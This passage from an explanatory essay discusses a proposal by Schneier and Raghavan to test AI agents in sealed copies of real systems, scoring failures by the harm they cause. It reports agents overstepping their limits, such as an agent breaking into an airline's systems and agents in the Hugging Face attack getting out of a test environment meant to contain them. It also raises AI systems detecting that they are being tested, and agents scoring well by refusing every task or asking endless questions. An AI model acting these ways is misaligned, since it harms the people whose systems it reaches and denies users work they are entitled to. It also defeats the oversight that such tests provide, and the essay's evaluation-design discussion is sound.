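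A test can find such behaviour only if it makes the behaviour possible. Schneier and Raghavan propose giving agents real tools in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. They would also run the same model with different amounts of freedom, because how far an agent overreaches depends partly on its harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that controls which tools the model can use and when it has to check with someone.

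One proposed test would weight each failure by the harm it does instead of just counting failures. Suppose two agents each carry out 1,000 tasks. One orders the wrong coffee 30 times, at a cost of £3 each. The other makes one mistake, a break-in at an airline that costs £50,000 to put right. The second agent fails less often but does more than 500 times as much damage. The test also has to measure whether agents finish their work, because otherwise an agent that refused every task or asked endless questions would get a perfect score.

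Rare failures make this difficult. If an agent breaks into something once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. It would take about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One reader objected that AI systems can behave in too many ways for anyone to test, and that they can tell, or soon will be able to, when someone is testing them. Another compared the plan to leaving a toddler alone with a loaded gun in a safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that comparison somewhat, since OpenAI had also been testing its agents in an environment that was supposed to contain them.

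Schneier and Raghavan also suggest that the measure could help courts decide who is responsible. A user would be responsible for the plain meaning of her request, and if the machine departed from that meaning, the misbehaviour would be the machine's. A reader objected that people who choose an unreliable tool should bear the consequences, just as a builder who uses bad steel isn't excused because he didn't mean the bridge to collapse. The reader is right that blaming the machine compensates nobody. But the builder may have a claim against whoever sold him the steel, and Ayres and Balkin's approach would similarly let courts hold an AI's designers responsible as well as its users.

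The idea of a reasonable person works better here than it did for best efforts, because however capable the machine is, the woman's request means what it would if she had made it to a person. The meaning of "getting coffee" does vary between people, as Schneier and Raghavan admit, and people misunderstand each other more easily the more they differ in age and culture.

The measure could still penalise a machine for knowing its user well. Suppose the woman tells it to get a good price for the house, and it turns down the highest offer because the buyer is a developer. It knows she doesn't want to sell to one, though she has never said so. Judges who saw only her instruction would probably conclude that the machine had ignored her. They could judge it correctly only if they knew as much about her wishes as it did.
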